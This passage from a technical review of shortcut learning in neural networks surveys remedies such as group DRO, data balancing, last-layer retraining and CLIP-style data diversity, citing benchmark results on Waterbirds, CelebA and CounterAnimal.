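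Eisenstein also argued that single words are almost always correlated with labels, so a rule that calls every such correlation spurious would apply to nearly every word. People need knowledge of the subject to decide which correlations threaten a model's reliability. This seems the better view. A company that sorts film reviews has no reason to want a model that ignores "amazing", as long as the model can override that cue when the rest of the sentence contradicts it. Gardner's standard is more useful for designing tests of language understanding, because a model shouldn't be able to score well on them by using single words alone.

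### From toy models to real networks

Small models are useful for refuting general claims, so it doesn't matter here that the model in the two-feature example has only two weights. The example shows that a learner does not always use a perfect feature when the data contains one. When the model is trained for longer, it also shows that a learner that sees only correlations does not have to keep relying on a shortcut.

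These results are much weaker evidence about how often networks take shortcuts in practice. Hermann and colleagues call shortcut bias an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures, but their proof covers very wide two-layer networks. In a toy dataset, the researcher decides what the features are and how prominent to make each one, whereas a photograph has no predefined list of features. Calling grass "simple" after a network has used it doesn't explain why the network did so. The measures of availability would be more convincing if they predicted, before training, which of several cues a network would use in ordinary photographs.

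Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested part of this theory on larger networks. They trained pairs of image networks, one on clean pictures and one on pictures with a shortcut, such as a digit in the corner that nearly always indicated the label. They then copied some layers from the first network into the second to measure how much each group of layers contributed to the errors. Early layers contributed mostly by picking up the shortcut, and later layers mostly by losing the intended features. This loss is roughly what gradient starvation would predict. But the pattern varied a lot between datasets and architectures, and they doubted that a single remedy aimed at particular layers would work for all of them.

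Most of the theory also assumes that training starts from random weights, while developers now usually start from a network already trained on a large collection of text or pictures. That earlier training changes which features are easy to extract. The outline of a cow may be hard to extract from raw pixels but easy to extract from the output of a network that has already learned to recognise thousands of animals. If so, a cue's availability depends on what the network has learned before, and a theory that covers only the last stage of training cannot predict which cue will be easier.

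## Experiments that try to remove shortcuts

A successful remedy gives evidence about why a network relies on a shortcut. If a network stops relying on backgrounds when it is trained on pictures with more varied ones, the original pictures were at least part of the cause. If a remedy works by changing only how the network combines features it already has, the network must have learned useful features that its answers didn't reflect. Researchers have tried both kinds of remedy, mostly on the same few benchmarks.

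### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, created the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The network has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or lake, and 95% of the landbirds appear in front of a forest.

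| | Land background | Water background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

(Some later papers print these numbers with the two kinds of bird swapped, which doesn't fit the way Sagawa and colleagues describe the dataset.)

A rule that uses only the background is right for 95% of the training pictures and wrong for every picture in the two small groups. In the test and validation sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so there are enough pictures from these groups to measure worst-group accuracy. Developers use the validation set to choose between trained networks.

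### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all training pictures, where the loss measures how wrong the network is on one picture. The 56 waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the set, so getting all of them wrong costs little. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimised the average loss of whichever group was doing worst, a method called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO:

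$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $n_g$ is the number of training pictures in group $g$, and $\ell$ is the loss. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the group's loss is high, which gives that group's pictures more influence on the parameters. Training therefore requires a group label for every picture, though the network doesn't need the labels afterwards.

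With the usual training settings, group DRO helped much less than one might expect. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9%, but did not improve it on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which networks have to recognise blond hair and very few of the men are blond. This was because a large network can memorise its training pictures, after which the training loss is almost zero for every group and the worst group hardly differs from the rest.

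Sagawa and colleagues then prevented memorisation by penalising large parameters or by stopping after one pass through the data. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| | Ordinary, training set | Ordinary, test set | Group DRO, training set | Group DRO, test set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual settings | 100% | 60.0% | 100% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
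| Early stopping | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |

Preventing memorisation made ordinary training much worse. The network could no longer store the exceptions one by one, so it stopped fitting them. The 21.3% accuracy is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the network was mostly following the background.

Small groups are easier to memorise, so Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a constant they tuned. This term is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land. With the strong penalty, adding the term raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

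In the final comparison, with settings tuned for every method, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% with ordinary training, 88.0% with sampling equally often from each group, and 91.4% with group DRO. Average accuracy, weighted by the group sizes in the training set, fell from 97.0% with ordinary training to 93.5% with group DRO. Some loss is natural because the background helps on the two large groups.

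### Balancing by throwing pictures away

If equal sampling gets most of the benefit, the special objective may not be needed. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested an even cruder method, which discards pictures at random until every group is the same size as the smallest. On Waterbirds this leaves 224 of the 4,795 pictures, 56 in each of the four groups.

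The experiments compared methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and two language datasets. In MultiNLI, the shortcut is the link between words like "never" and the contradiction label. In CivilComments, a collection of online comments, it is the link between mentions of groups such as Muslims and the label "toxic". The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
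| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Equal sampling from groups | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Discarding to equal groups | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

The networks had already trained on ImageNet or on large amounts of text, so they didn't have to learn what a bird looks like from 224 pictures. The result is still good evidence for the dataset-design explanation. It also counts against the idea that networks fail on rare cases only because they have seen too few of them, because discarding pictures raised the share of waterbirds on land from about 1% to 25% but left their number at 56.

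MultiNLI is the exception. Only about 7% of its hypotheses contain one of the negation words, so the shortcut doesn't help on most examples, and balancing the groups discards more than 95% of the data. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that this loss cancels the benefit of removing a mild correlation, and that group DRO can correct the correlation more gently.

Ordinary training reached 85.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, compared with 63.7% in Sagawa and colleagues', although both teams used a pretrained ResNet-50. Group DRO's advantage shrank from 28 points to less than 2. The likely reason is that Idrissi and colleagues searched more thoroughly for good settings. They tried 50 combinations for each method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set, so even ordinary training benefited from group labels. When they chose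 by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy averaged over the four datasets fell by 15.6 points for ordinary training and 14.9 for group DRO. They concluded that group labels matter more for choosing between models than for training them.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer multiplies each feature from the earlier layers by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each class. A network that answers by background might have no good features for birds, or it might have them and give them too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, separated these possibilities as follows:

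1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the skewed data.
2. Discard its last layer and freeze all the others.
3. Take a small set of other pictures, with equal numbers from every group. (They used part of the validation set.)
4. Run these pictures through the frozen layers and fit a new last layer to the resulting features by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
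5. Repeat this with ten random balanced samples and average the weights.

Retraining only the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. The earlier layers were frozen, so they must already have contained good features for birds and hair.

Kirichenko and colleagues also checked this more directly by testing networks on images of birds on a plain grey background. The table shows worst-group accuracy for networks that differ only in their training images.

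| Training pictures | Test on ordinary backgrounds | Test on grey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row never saw a bird on the wrong background during this training, but it recognised birds on grey almost as well as the network trained only on grey. When a background was present, however, it influenced the network's prediction more than the bird did.

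ImageNet contains many kinds of bird, so these networks probably had bird features before they saw Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with a handwritten 0 or 1 above something harder to classify. When the digit always matched the label in training, the networks scored 0% on pictures where the digit and the lower half indicated different labels. A new last layer could still classify the lower half if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or truck. When the digit matched the label in only 99% of the training pictures, a new last layer classified cars and trucks nearly as well as possible. So a shortcut can stop a network from learning the intended feature, but in these experiments this happened only when the shortcut always matched the label and was much easier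 to learn than the intended feature.

The method did less to reduce reliance on texture. Fitting a new last layer to stylised pictures raised the shape bias of a ResNet-50 from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them gave 81.4%. Changing only the last layer therefore produced about a fifth of the increase. Kirichenko and colleagues also measured the network that Geirhos and colleagues had trained on both stylised and ordinary pictures, then briefly on ImageNet alone. Its shape bias was 20.5%, slightly lower than the standard network's, so its better accuracy doesn't come from answering by shape more often.

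Tsoy and Konstantinov gave pretrained networks a shortcut that worked in nearly every training picture. Training just the last layer on clean pictures removed 67% to 88% of the extra errors, depending on the dataset and architecture, which fits Kirichenko and colleagues' results. But on two of the three datasets, training the earlier layers on clean pictures and the last layer on skewed ones worked even better, leaving hardly any extra errors. Most of the extra errors therefore required both earlier layers that made the shortcut easy to use and a last layer that used it.

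### Learning from a first network's mistakes

All these methods need group labels, at least for a small set of pictures. *Just Train Twice* (2021) proposed a way to avoid using them during training. The method trains a network briefly, collects the pictures it gets wrong, and trains a second network on data that repeats those pictures, with 4 to 100 copies of each in Idrissi and colleagues' tests. If the first network has learned little besides the background, its mistakes will mostly be birds on the wrong background, and repeating them partly balances the data.

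*Just Train Twice* assumes that the network learns the shortcut first, so the pictures it gets wrong are those where the shortcut fails. This is plausible for Waterbirds, but the network can also get a picture wrong because the bird is tiny or the picture is mislabelled, and repeating a mislabelled picture in training makes things worse. In Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, the method had a worst-group accuracy of 85.6% on Waterbirds, against 85.5% for equally well-tuned ordinary training.

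It also needs group labels to choose its settings. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, list its published score on Waterbirds as 86.7%, obtained using a validation set with group labels. When they ran it without those labels, it scored 71.2%, only two points above their ordinary training. On hospital records of heart patients, it reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.3% to 67.2%.

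Their own method, MARLA, also starts from a network's mistakes but restricts what the correction can change. They hold back a fifth of the training data and give more weight to the examples for which the network assigns more probability to wrong answers. They then find the few directions in feature space along which the heavily weighted examples vary most, and adjust the network's answers only along those directions. Without group labels, MARLA raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 90.1% on Waterbirds, from 57.6% to 82.8% on CelebA and from 41.7% to 75.3% on a set of chest X-rays. On MultiNLI it gained only about three points. MARLA can't supply features that the network never learned, and wrong labels can also lead to wrong corrections.

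The Waterbirds result is less impressive than it looks because the validation set has as many birds on the wrong background as on the right one. Choosing settings with that set helps developers reduce reliance on the shortcut, even without group labels. Developers don't get this help with CelebA or the X-rays, so the gains there are better evidence.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, used networks' mistakes to choose training data. They first trained a network to be as biased as possible by repeatedly giving more weight to the examples it found easiest. They then froze it and trained a second network, adding its output to the first one's so that the second gained little by learning the same shortcut. They scored how hard each example was for each network. They kept examples that were hard for the biased network and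 filled the remaining places with others, chosen by how hard they were for the second network.

Ordinary training on 10% of Waterbirds, chosen in this way, gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, compared with 81.2% for training on all the data with balanced classes. Selecting 10% suits this benchmark well, because that is about 480 pictures and the dataset has 240 birds on the wrong background, which could make up half the selection if all were found. This doesn't fully explain the success, since worst-group accuracy also rose from 56.6% to 83.4% on a set of coloured digits in which only 0.5% of the training pictures break the link between colour and label.

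### Edited, filtered and adversarial examples

Language datasets seldom come with a list of groups, so researchers have often changed the examples instead. In counterfactual editing, a writer changes a text just enough to reverse its label, for instance by turning "The plot is silly, but I loved it" into "The plot is silly, and I hated it". The word "silly" now appears once with each label, so it doesn't predict the label. But "loved" and "hated" predict the label better than before, and a model may learn only the kinds of words that writers tend to change.

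Adversarial filtering deletes the examples that a simple model gets right, on the theory that it got them right by using shortcuts. In adversarial collection, people write new examples and keep the ones that a current model gets wrong. Both methods target the weaknesses of one model, so another model can still use shortcuts that the first one did not.

Adding counterexamples to the training data can improve a model's results on some new tests and worsen them on others. The counterexamples McCoy and colleagues added to MultiNLI fixed BERT's answers on one sentence pattern that the additions didn't cover but ruined them on another.

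Fazla and Hashemi's comparison illustrates how filtering can go wrong, though with images rather than text. Besides their own method, they tried keeping only the hardest 10% of the data according to a standard difficulty score, which is close to what adversarial filtering does. MetaShift and UrbanCars-B are two more image benchmarks with known shortcuts. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training data | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
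| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All pictures | 81.2% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Random 10% | 62.2% | 1.8% | 66.0% | 51.1% |
| Hardest 10% | 88.1% | 52.7% | 35.2% | 28.5% |
| Fazla and Hashemi's 10% | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

Keeping the hardest pictures worked much better than choosing at random on Waterbirds and the coloured digits, but much worse on MetaShift and UrbanCars-B. A picture can be hard because the shortcut fails or because the object itself is hard to recognise, and a single score doesn't separate the two cases. On MetaShift and UrbanCars-B, filtering probably kept too many pictures whose objects were hard to recognise.

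### Tests of invariance

Another remedy, based on the causal argument, is invariant risk minimisation, which tries to keep only the correlations that hold in every environment. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested nine algorithms on seven datasets, each with data from several sources. Invariant risk minimisation and similar methods did not beat ordinary training that was carefully implemented and tuned.

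They also argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. Choosing settings is a particularly serious problem for invariance methods, because ordinary test accuracy favours settings that leave the shortcut in place, as in the river example.

Invariant risk minimisation can outperform ordinary training. In one of Gourabathina and colleagues' tests on chest X-rays, its worst-group accuracy was 71.4%, compared with 41.7% for ordinary training. But a method that only retrained the classifier with equal numbers from each class scored 71.1% without using any groups in training, so the X-ray result is little evidence that invariance caused the improvement.

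These results count against the method but are weak evidence about Pearl's general argument. A benchmark has only a few environments, while the method's theorem can require hundreds.

### Training on images that mature

Another approach keeps the same pictures and labels but varies the pictures' blur, colour and contrast during training. Newborn babies have blurred vision with little colour and contrast. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and adjusted the training images to follow the same development. In one version, each pass through the data represented two months of life.

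They imitated poor contrast vision by splitting each picture into wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and deleting the faint ones. At age $t$ in months, they deleted every pattern weaker than

$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1 - C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\, 1)},$$

where $P_{\max}$ is the strength of the strongest pattern in the picture and $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set how poor vision is at birth and how fast it improves. As sensitivity approaches 1, the threshold falls to zero and the network gets the whole picture.

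A ResNet-50 trained normally on 1.5 million images had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. Lu and colleagues trained three versions with maturing images. The version tuned for accuracy had a shape bias of 0.70 and an accuracy of 65.0%. A middle version reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost about 4.3 points of accuracy. The version tuned for shape reached 0.90, which is within the human range, but also lost accuracy.

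Contrast mattered most. Maturing contrast alone gave a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for maturing sharpness alone. Order also mattered, because showing the same degraded images in random order produced fewer answers based on shape. This suggests that what a network learns early affects what it relies on later, even when it sees clear images at the end.

Kim and colleagues showed that shape bias is a flawed measure, so a second test is useful. Lu and colleagues used pictures in which the elements of a scene together form a large, simple shape. The network with the highest shape bias named the hidden shape in 36.2% of them, compared with 8.7% for ordinary training and 14.3% for a network trained on stylised pictures. The score is still low, but it suggests that the network learned something about overall shape from the maturing images that it would not have learned from stylised pictures.

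This result doesn't fit neatly with the dataset-design explanation, because the photographs and their labels were the same in both kinds of training. Changing only the order and clarity of the views changed which cue the network used. This training probably wouldn't help with every shortcut. A metal marker on a chest X-ray, for example, is bright and sharply outlined, so it would probably remain visible when faint detail is lost.

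### More shortcuts than anyone has listed

Real pictures usually contain several shortcuts. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, the 2023 paper by Li and colleagues from which UrbanCars-B derives, found that reducing a network's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another. Gradient starvation could explain this. If developers remove the strong cue that kept the network from learning the others, the errors return, and the network learns whatever reduces them fastest. That may be the intended feature or, as with the knee X-rays, another shortcut.

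Balancing every cue soon becomes impossible as the number of cues grows. Suppose there are several independent cues, and each points to the wrong class in 5% of pictures. With two cues, both would be wrong in 0.25% of pictures, or about 12 pictures in a dataset the size of Waterbirds. With five cues, two classes would split into 64 groups, and all five cues would be wrong in fewer than one picture in three million.

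An incomplete or slightly wrong list of shortcuts can still help. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their CelebA experiment without giving group DRO the label for male. They used a label for lipstick instead, along with four irrelevant ones such as eyeglasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the correct label and 37.8% using ordinary training. However, lipstick is a good proxy for sex in celebrity photographs, and an unknown shortcut may not have one.

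Gourabathina and colleagues trained group DRO on CivilComments with labels for only one group at a time, such as comments that mention Muslims, and measured accuracy on all the groups. It scored between 62.9% and 66.7%, compared with 48.0% for ordinary training, so the unlabeled groups seem to have benefited too. They also proved that this benefit isn't guaranteed. For at least one group, if its labels are left out, either ordinary training would have done just as well on the remaining groups, or group DRO can return a model that does worse than ordinary training on the omitted group. The proof doesn't show how often the second outcome occurs.

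The dataset-design explanation therefore works well when developers know the cue. A balanced set of 224 pictures was enough to retrain a good bird classifier, and in most of these tests the network already had the features it needed. The explanation is less convincing as a complete account, because memorisation, the choice of settings and the order of training all changed the result while the dataset stayed the same. People also still have to decide what to balance, which is the hardest part of the job.

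Methods that work without group labels reduce this dependence, but they assume that whatever the network learns first is the shortcut. This assumption can be wrong, because an easy feature is sometimes the intended one. Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the Waterbirds task, making the background the correct answer and the bird the misleading cue, and got similar results. If every bird were on its usual background, the two tasks would have identical labels, and no method could tell from the images and labels which task the developers intended.

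## Whether larger models and datasets rely less on shortcuts

"Scale" can mean the number of parameters in a network, the number of examples it learns from, or how diverse those examples are. For a cow classifier, more diverse data would include pictures from beaches, barns and snowfields as well as pastures. Network size, dataset size and diversity tend to grow together, because a company that pays for a very large network usually also trains it on a very large collection from all over the web. Most comparisons between small and large systems therefore can't separate their effects.

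In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues expected more data to do little to reduce shortcut learning, because even large and varied datasets contain systematic biases. The theory also predicts that adding more data from the same source won't change which cue a network initially favours. Neither argument establishes how larger networks or data from more sources affect reliance on shortcuts.

### Larger networks can memorise the exceptions

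Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found that extra parameters can make a network rely more on a shortcut. They used Waterbirds and CelebA to test overparameterised networks, which have more parameters than they need to fit every training example perfectly. They divided each example's loss by its group's share of the data so that small groups counted as much as large ones in the training objective.

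Widening a network trained on CelebA lowered its average error but raised its error on the worst group, from 25.6% in the smallest version to more than 60% in versions that fitted the training pictures perfectly. A second experiment, on Waterbirds, varied the size of a simple classifier that used features from a frozen network. The best small classifier misclassified 26.6% of the worst group, while every overparameterised one misclassified at least 42.4%.

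The explanation depends on how many examples a network has to memorise. A network that follows the shortcut has to memorise every exception to it, while one that follows the intended feature has to memorise the examples in which that feature is unclear, such as a bird half hidden by reeds. A small network can't memorise enough of either set, so the extra weight on the exceptions pushes it towards the intended feature. A large network can memorise either set, and training favours whichever solution needs less memorising.

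The settings of their simulation make this concrete. It had 3,000 examples, and the shortcut pointed to the wrong label in 10% of them, or 300. The intended feature consisted of 100 numbers, each equal to the label ($+1$ or $-1$) plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. Adding up the 100 numbers gives a signal of 100 and noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100} \times 10 = 100$. Even the best rule based on these numbers therefore has an error rate of

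$$\Phi\left(-\tfrac{100}{100}\right) = \Phi(-1) \approx 15.9\%,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is about 476 examples. The shortcut had very little noise, so a network that follows it has to memorise only the 300 exceptions. In the simulation, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, and the error of very large models levelled off at about 55%.

When exceptions to the shortcut were as common as the other examples, a network that followed the shortcut would have had to memorise 1,500 of them. Large models then did better on the worst group than small ones. Extra parameters also stopped hurting when noise replaced the shortcut. They therefore hurt only when exceptions are rare and the shortcut is clearer than the intended feature.

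Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this for linear models that have many extra noise inputs, which they can use to memorise examples. Let $n$ be the number of training examples, $n_{\min}$ the number of exceptions and $\sigma^2$ the strength of the noise inputs. For some positive constants $a$, $b$ and $c$,

$$\|w_{\text{shortcut}}\|^2 \le a + \frac{b\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \|w_{\text{intended}}\|^2 \ge \frac{c\, n}{\sigma^2}.$$

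The left side of each formula is the total squared size of the weights needed for a perfect fit. When few examples break the shortcut, fitting the data with it takes smaller weights, and gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest weights. In one setting, the worst-group error was at least two-thirds for a large enough model and below one-quarter for a model without the noise inputs. About one in 2,000 examples breaks the shortcut in that setting, compared with one in 20 in Waterbirds.

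Like group DRO, giving the exceptions extra weight does little once a network has memorised them. Discarding examples from the large groups helps because the network then has fewer unclear examples to memorise if it follows the intended feature. In the simulation, cutting the data to 300 exceptions and 300 other examples would reduce the number of these unclear examples from 476 to about 95. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues trained a large network on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the data and reduced its worst-group error to 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network.

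### Size helps more after pretraining

With ordinary training, which gives small groups no extra weight, Sagawa and colleagues found poor worst-group results at every size. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, studied ordinary training more widely, using several image network designs and the language model BERT. Larger networks never did worse on the worst group in their comparisons. Among networks pretrained on other data, larger ones did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, but size made little difference on CelebA. Moving from an 18-layer to a 152-layer pretrained ResNet cut worst-group error on Waterbirds by about 18%. Networks that started from random weights didn't improve with size on any of the datasets.

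This fits the finding that pretrained networks often contain good features for birds even when their answers depend on the background. A larger pretrained network probably has better features, so the birds are easier to use as a cue. But ordinary training can still favor the shortcut. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves for a simplified model that relying on a spurious feature can lower the error on data like the training data.

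The most impressive result for larger models comes from ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) reports that it had a shape bias of 87%, compared with 96% for people and 20% to 30% for most other networks. This was the highest score of any network at the time, although shape bias is a flawed measure. ViT-22B was also trained on about 4 billion labelled pictures, roughly 3,000 times as many as in the standard ImageNet training set, so its score can't be credited to parameters alone.

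ViT-e allows a cleaner comparison because it has 4 billion parameters and was trained on the same images as ViT-22B. The researchers froze both networks and trained a simple classifier on top of each. ImageNet accuracy barely changed, from 89.3% for ViT-e to 89.5% for ViT-22B. Accuracy on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual settings and from unusual angles, rose from 71.5% to 74.3%. This is good evidence that adding parameters helps even when the training images stay the same. But the gain is modest for a network more than five times as large, and some of it may come from handling odd angles better rather than from relying less on shortcuts.

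Djolonga and colleagues also trained classifiers on CelebA to predict labels such as "smiling", which correlate with gender. Larger networks were as likely as smaller ones to give different answers for men and women. The researchers attribute this to the labels, since an accurate network will reproduce any association between the labels and gender. But the largest network's accuracy differed less between men and women.

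### Reading an accuracy line

More accurate networks usually do better on shifted data too. A higher score on sketches, for example, may mean only that a network is better at recognising things in general. To separate the two effects, researchers plot many ImageNet-trained networks on a graph, with accuracy on ImageNet on one axis and accuracy on the shifted test on the other. The points fall close to a line. A network's effective robustness is its height above this line,

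$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{original}}(f)\big),$$

where $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a network with the same original accuracy.

The measure became important with CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a cow" and selecting the best match, so it needs no ImageNet training.

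Researchers built ImageNetV2 by repeating ImageNet's original collection procedure, and most ImageNet-trained networks lose about 12 percentage points on it. The line therefore predicts an ImageNetV2 accuracy of about 64% for a network that scores 76% on ImageNet. CLIP scored 76.2% on ImageNet and 70.1% on ImageNetV2, so its effective robustness was about 6 points. An ImageNet-trained network that scored 80% on ImageNet and 68% on ImageNetV2 would also exceed 64%, but its effective robustness would be zero because it would lie on the line.

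In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) cite earlier experiments that trained networks on random subsets of a dataset. Networks trained on more pictures were more accurate on both tests, but they moved along the line and not above it. These results support the 2020 expectation about more data of the same kind. Such data still helps, because a network further up the line makes fewer errors on shifted pictures.

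Effective robustness also measures reliance on shortcuts only indirectly. A sketch lacks colour, texture and background, so a good score on sketches doesn't show which of these cues a network has stopped using.

### Which part of CLIP's training mattered

Fang and colleagues considered five differences between CLIP and earlier networks that might explain CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, where the images came from, the captions used in training, the text used in testing, and the training objective, which rewards a network for matching related pairs.

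To test the effect of captions, researchers recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet pictures from Flickr. They trained one set of networks on the pictures with this text and another on the same pictures with ordinary labels. Both sets fell on roughly the same line, far below CLIP.

They also tried the reverse, training without a language model on about 15 million Flickr pictures from the YFCC collection. The network first learned from the pictures alone, then learned ImageNet's classes from the 11% whose captions named exactly one class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same collection. Its effective robustness was therefore similar.

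The other candidate causes contributed little. Varying the test texts changed effective robustness only as much as mixing in random guesses would. Networks trained on ImageNet with objectives like CLIP's stayed close to the line. Fang and colleagues concluded that the source of the training pictures accounts for nearly all of CLIP's robustness. Captions help indirectly by letting developers use varied pictures from the web without paying anyone to label them.

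This is strong evidence against the captions as the explanation, because the pictures stayed the same while the text changed. The evidence for diversity is weaker because Fang and colleagues changed where the pictures came from but didn't measure how diverse each collection was.

Near-copies of test pictures in CLIP's training data can't explain most of its gain in robustness. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed every training picture that was more similar to the test pictures than ImageNet's training pictures are. Models trained on the remaining data did almost as well and were still far more robust than ImageNet-trained networks with similar accuracy.

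If the benefit comes from diversity, combining sources should help too. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Quality Not Quantity* with six sources of captioned pictures, including Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo company Shutterstock. No source was best on every test. Shutterstock's pictures gave the best results on sketches, while Reddit's gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet.

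They then mixed YFCC with LAION, a collection of pictures from web pages in general. A model trained on 7.5 million pictures from each had an effective robustness between those of models trained on 15 million pictures from either source alone. Using all 30 million pictures didn't raise it. Adding a second source can therefore make a model less robust than training on the better source alone. But most of their training sets had at most 15 million pictures, so the result may not hold for billions.

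*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) controlled diversity more directly by adding pictures in particular styles. More styles helped CLIP recognise new classes in a style it had not seen. Clip art and paintings helped with sketches, while infographics and quick drawings did little. CLIP did worse on new classes in a style when it had seen some other classes in that style than when it had never seen the style. The style may have become a shortcut, because if only some classes appear as sketches in training, a sketch is evidence for those classes. Diversity spread unevenly across classes can therefore create a new spurious correlation.

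### Photographs chosen to mislead CLIP

Most of the tests on which CLIP looked robust predate CLIP and target the weaknesses of ImageNet-trained networks. ImageNet-A, for example, consists of pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a test built around CLIP's weaknesses instead.

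Researchers collected photographs of animals from iNaturalist, a website for wildlife observations, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then ran one CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each animal, photographs with the background where accuracy was highest went into the easy group, and those with the background where it was lowest went into the hard group. The resulting dataset has 45 kinds of animal and about 13,000 photographs. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass. For vultures, its accuracy was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees.

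The table gives results for some of the other models. ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-bigG are increasingly large vision transformers.

| Network | Training pictures | Easy group | Hard group | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION, 400 million | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION, 400 million | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 |
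| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp, 1 billion | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| VGG-11 | ImageNet | 73.4% | 56.1% | 17.3 |
| ConvNeXt-S | ImageNet | 88.3% | 80.0% | 8.3 |

Training on five times as many LAION pictures reduced the drop by less than 2 points. Training on DataComp, which is more strictly filtered, reduced it much more with half as many pictures. Larger networks also had smaller drops: on the same data, ViT-B dropped 20.0 points and ViT-bigG dropped 10.6. Wang and colleagues concluded that larger networks and better data help, but more data alone does not.

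The benefit of size looks smaller among networks that do equally well on the easy group. Between VGG-11 and ConvNeXt-S, two ImageNet-trained networks, the drop also shrinks by 9 points over nearly the same range of easy accuracy. Larger CLIP models therefore improved by about as much as expected from their higher accuracy. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for effective robustness, but these figures suggest that size has little separate effect.

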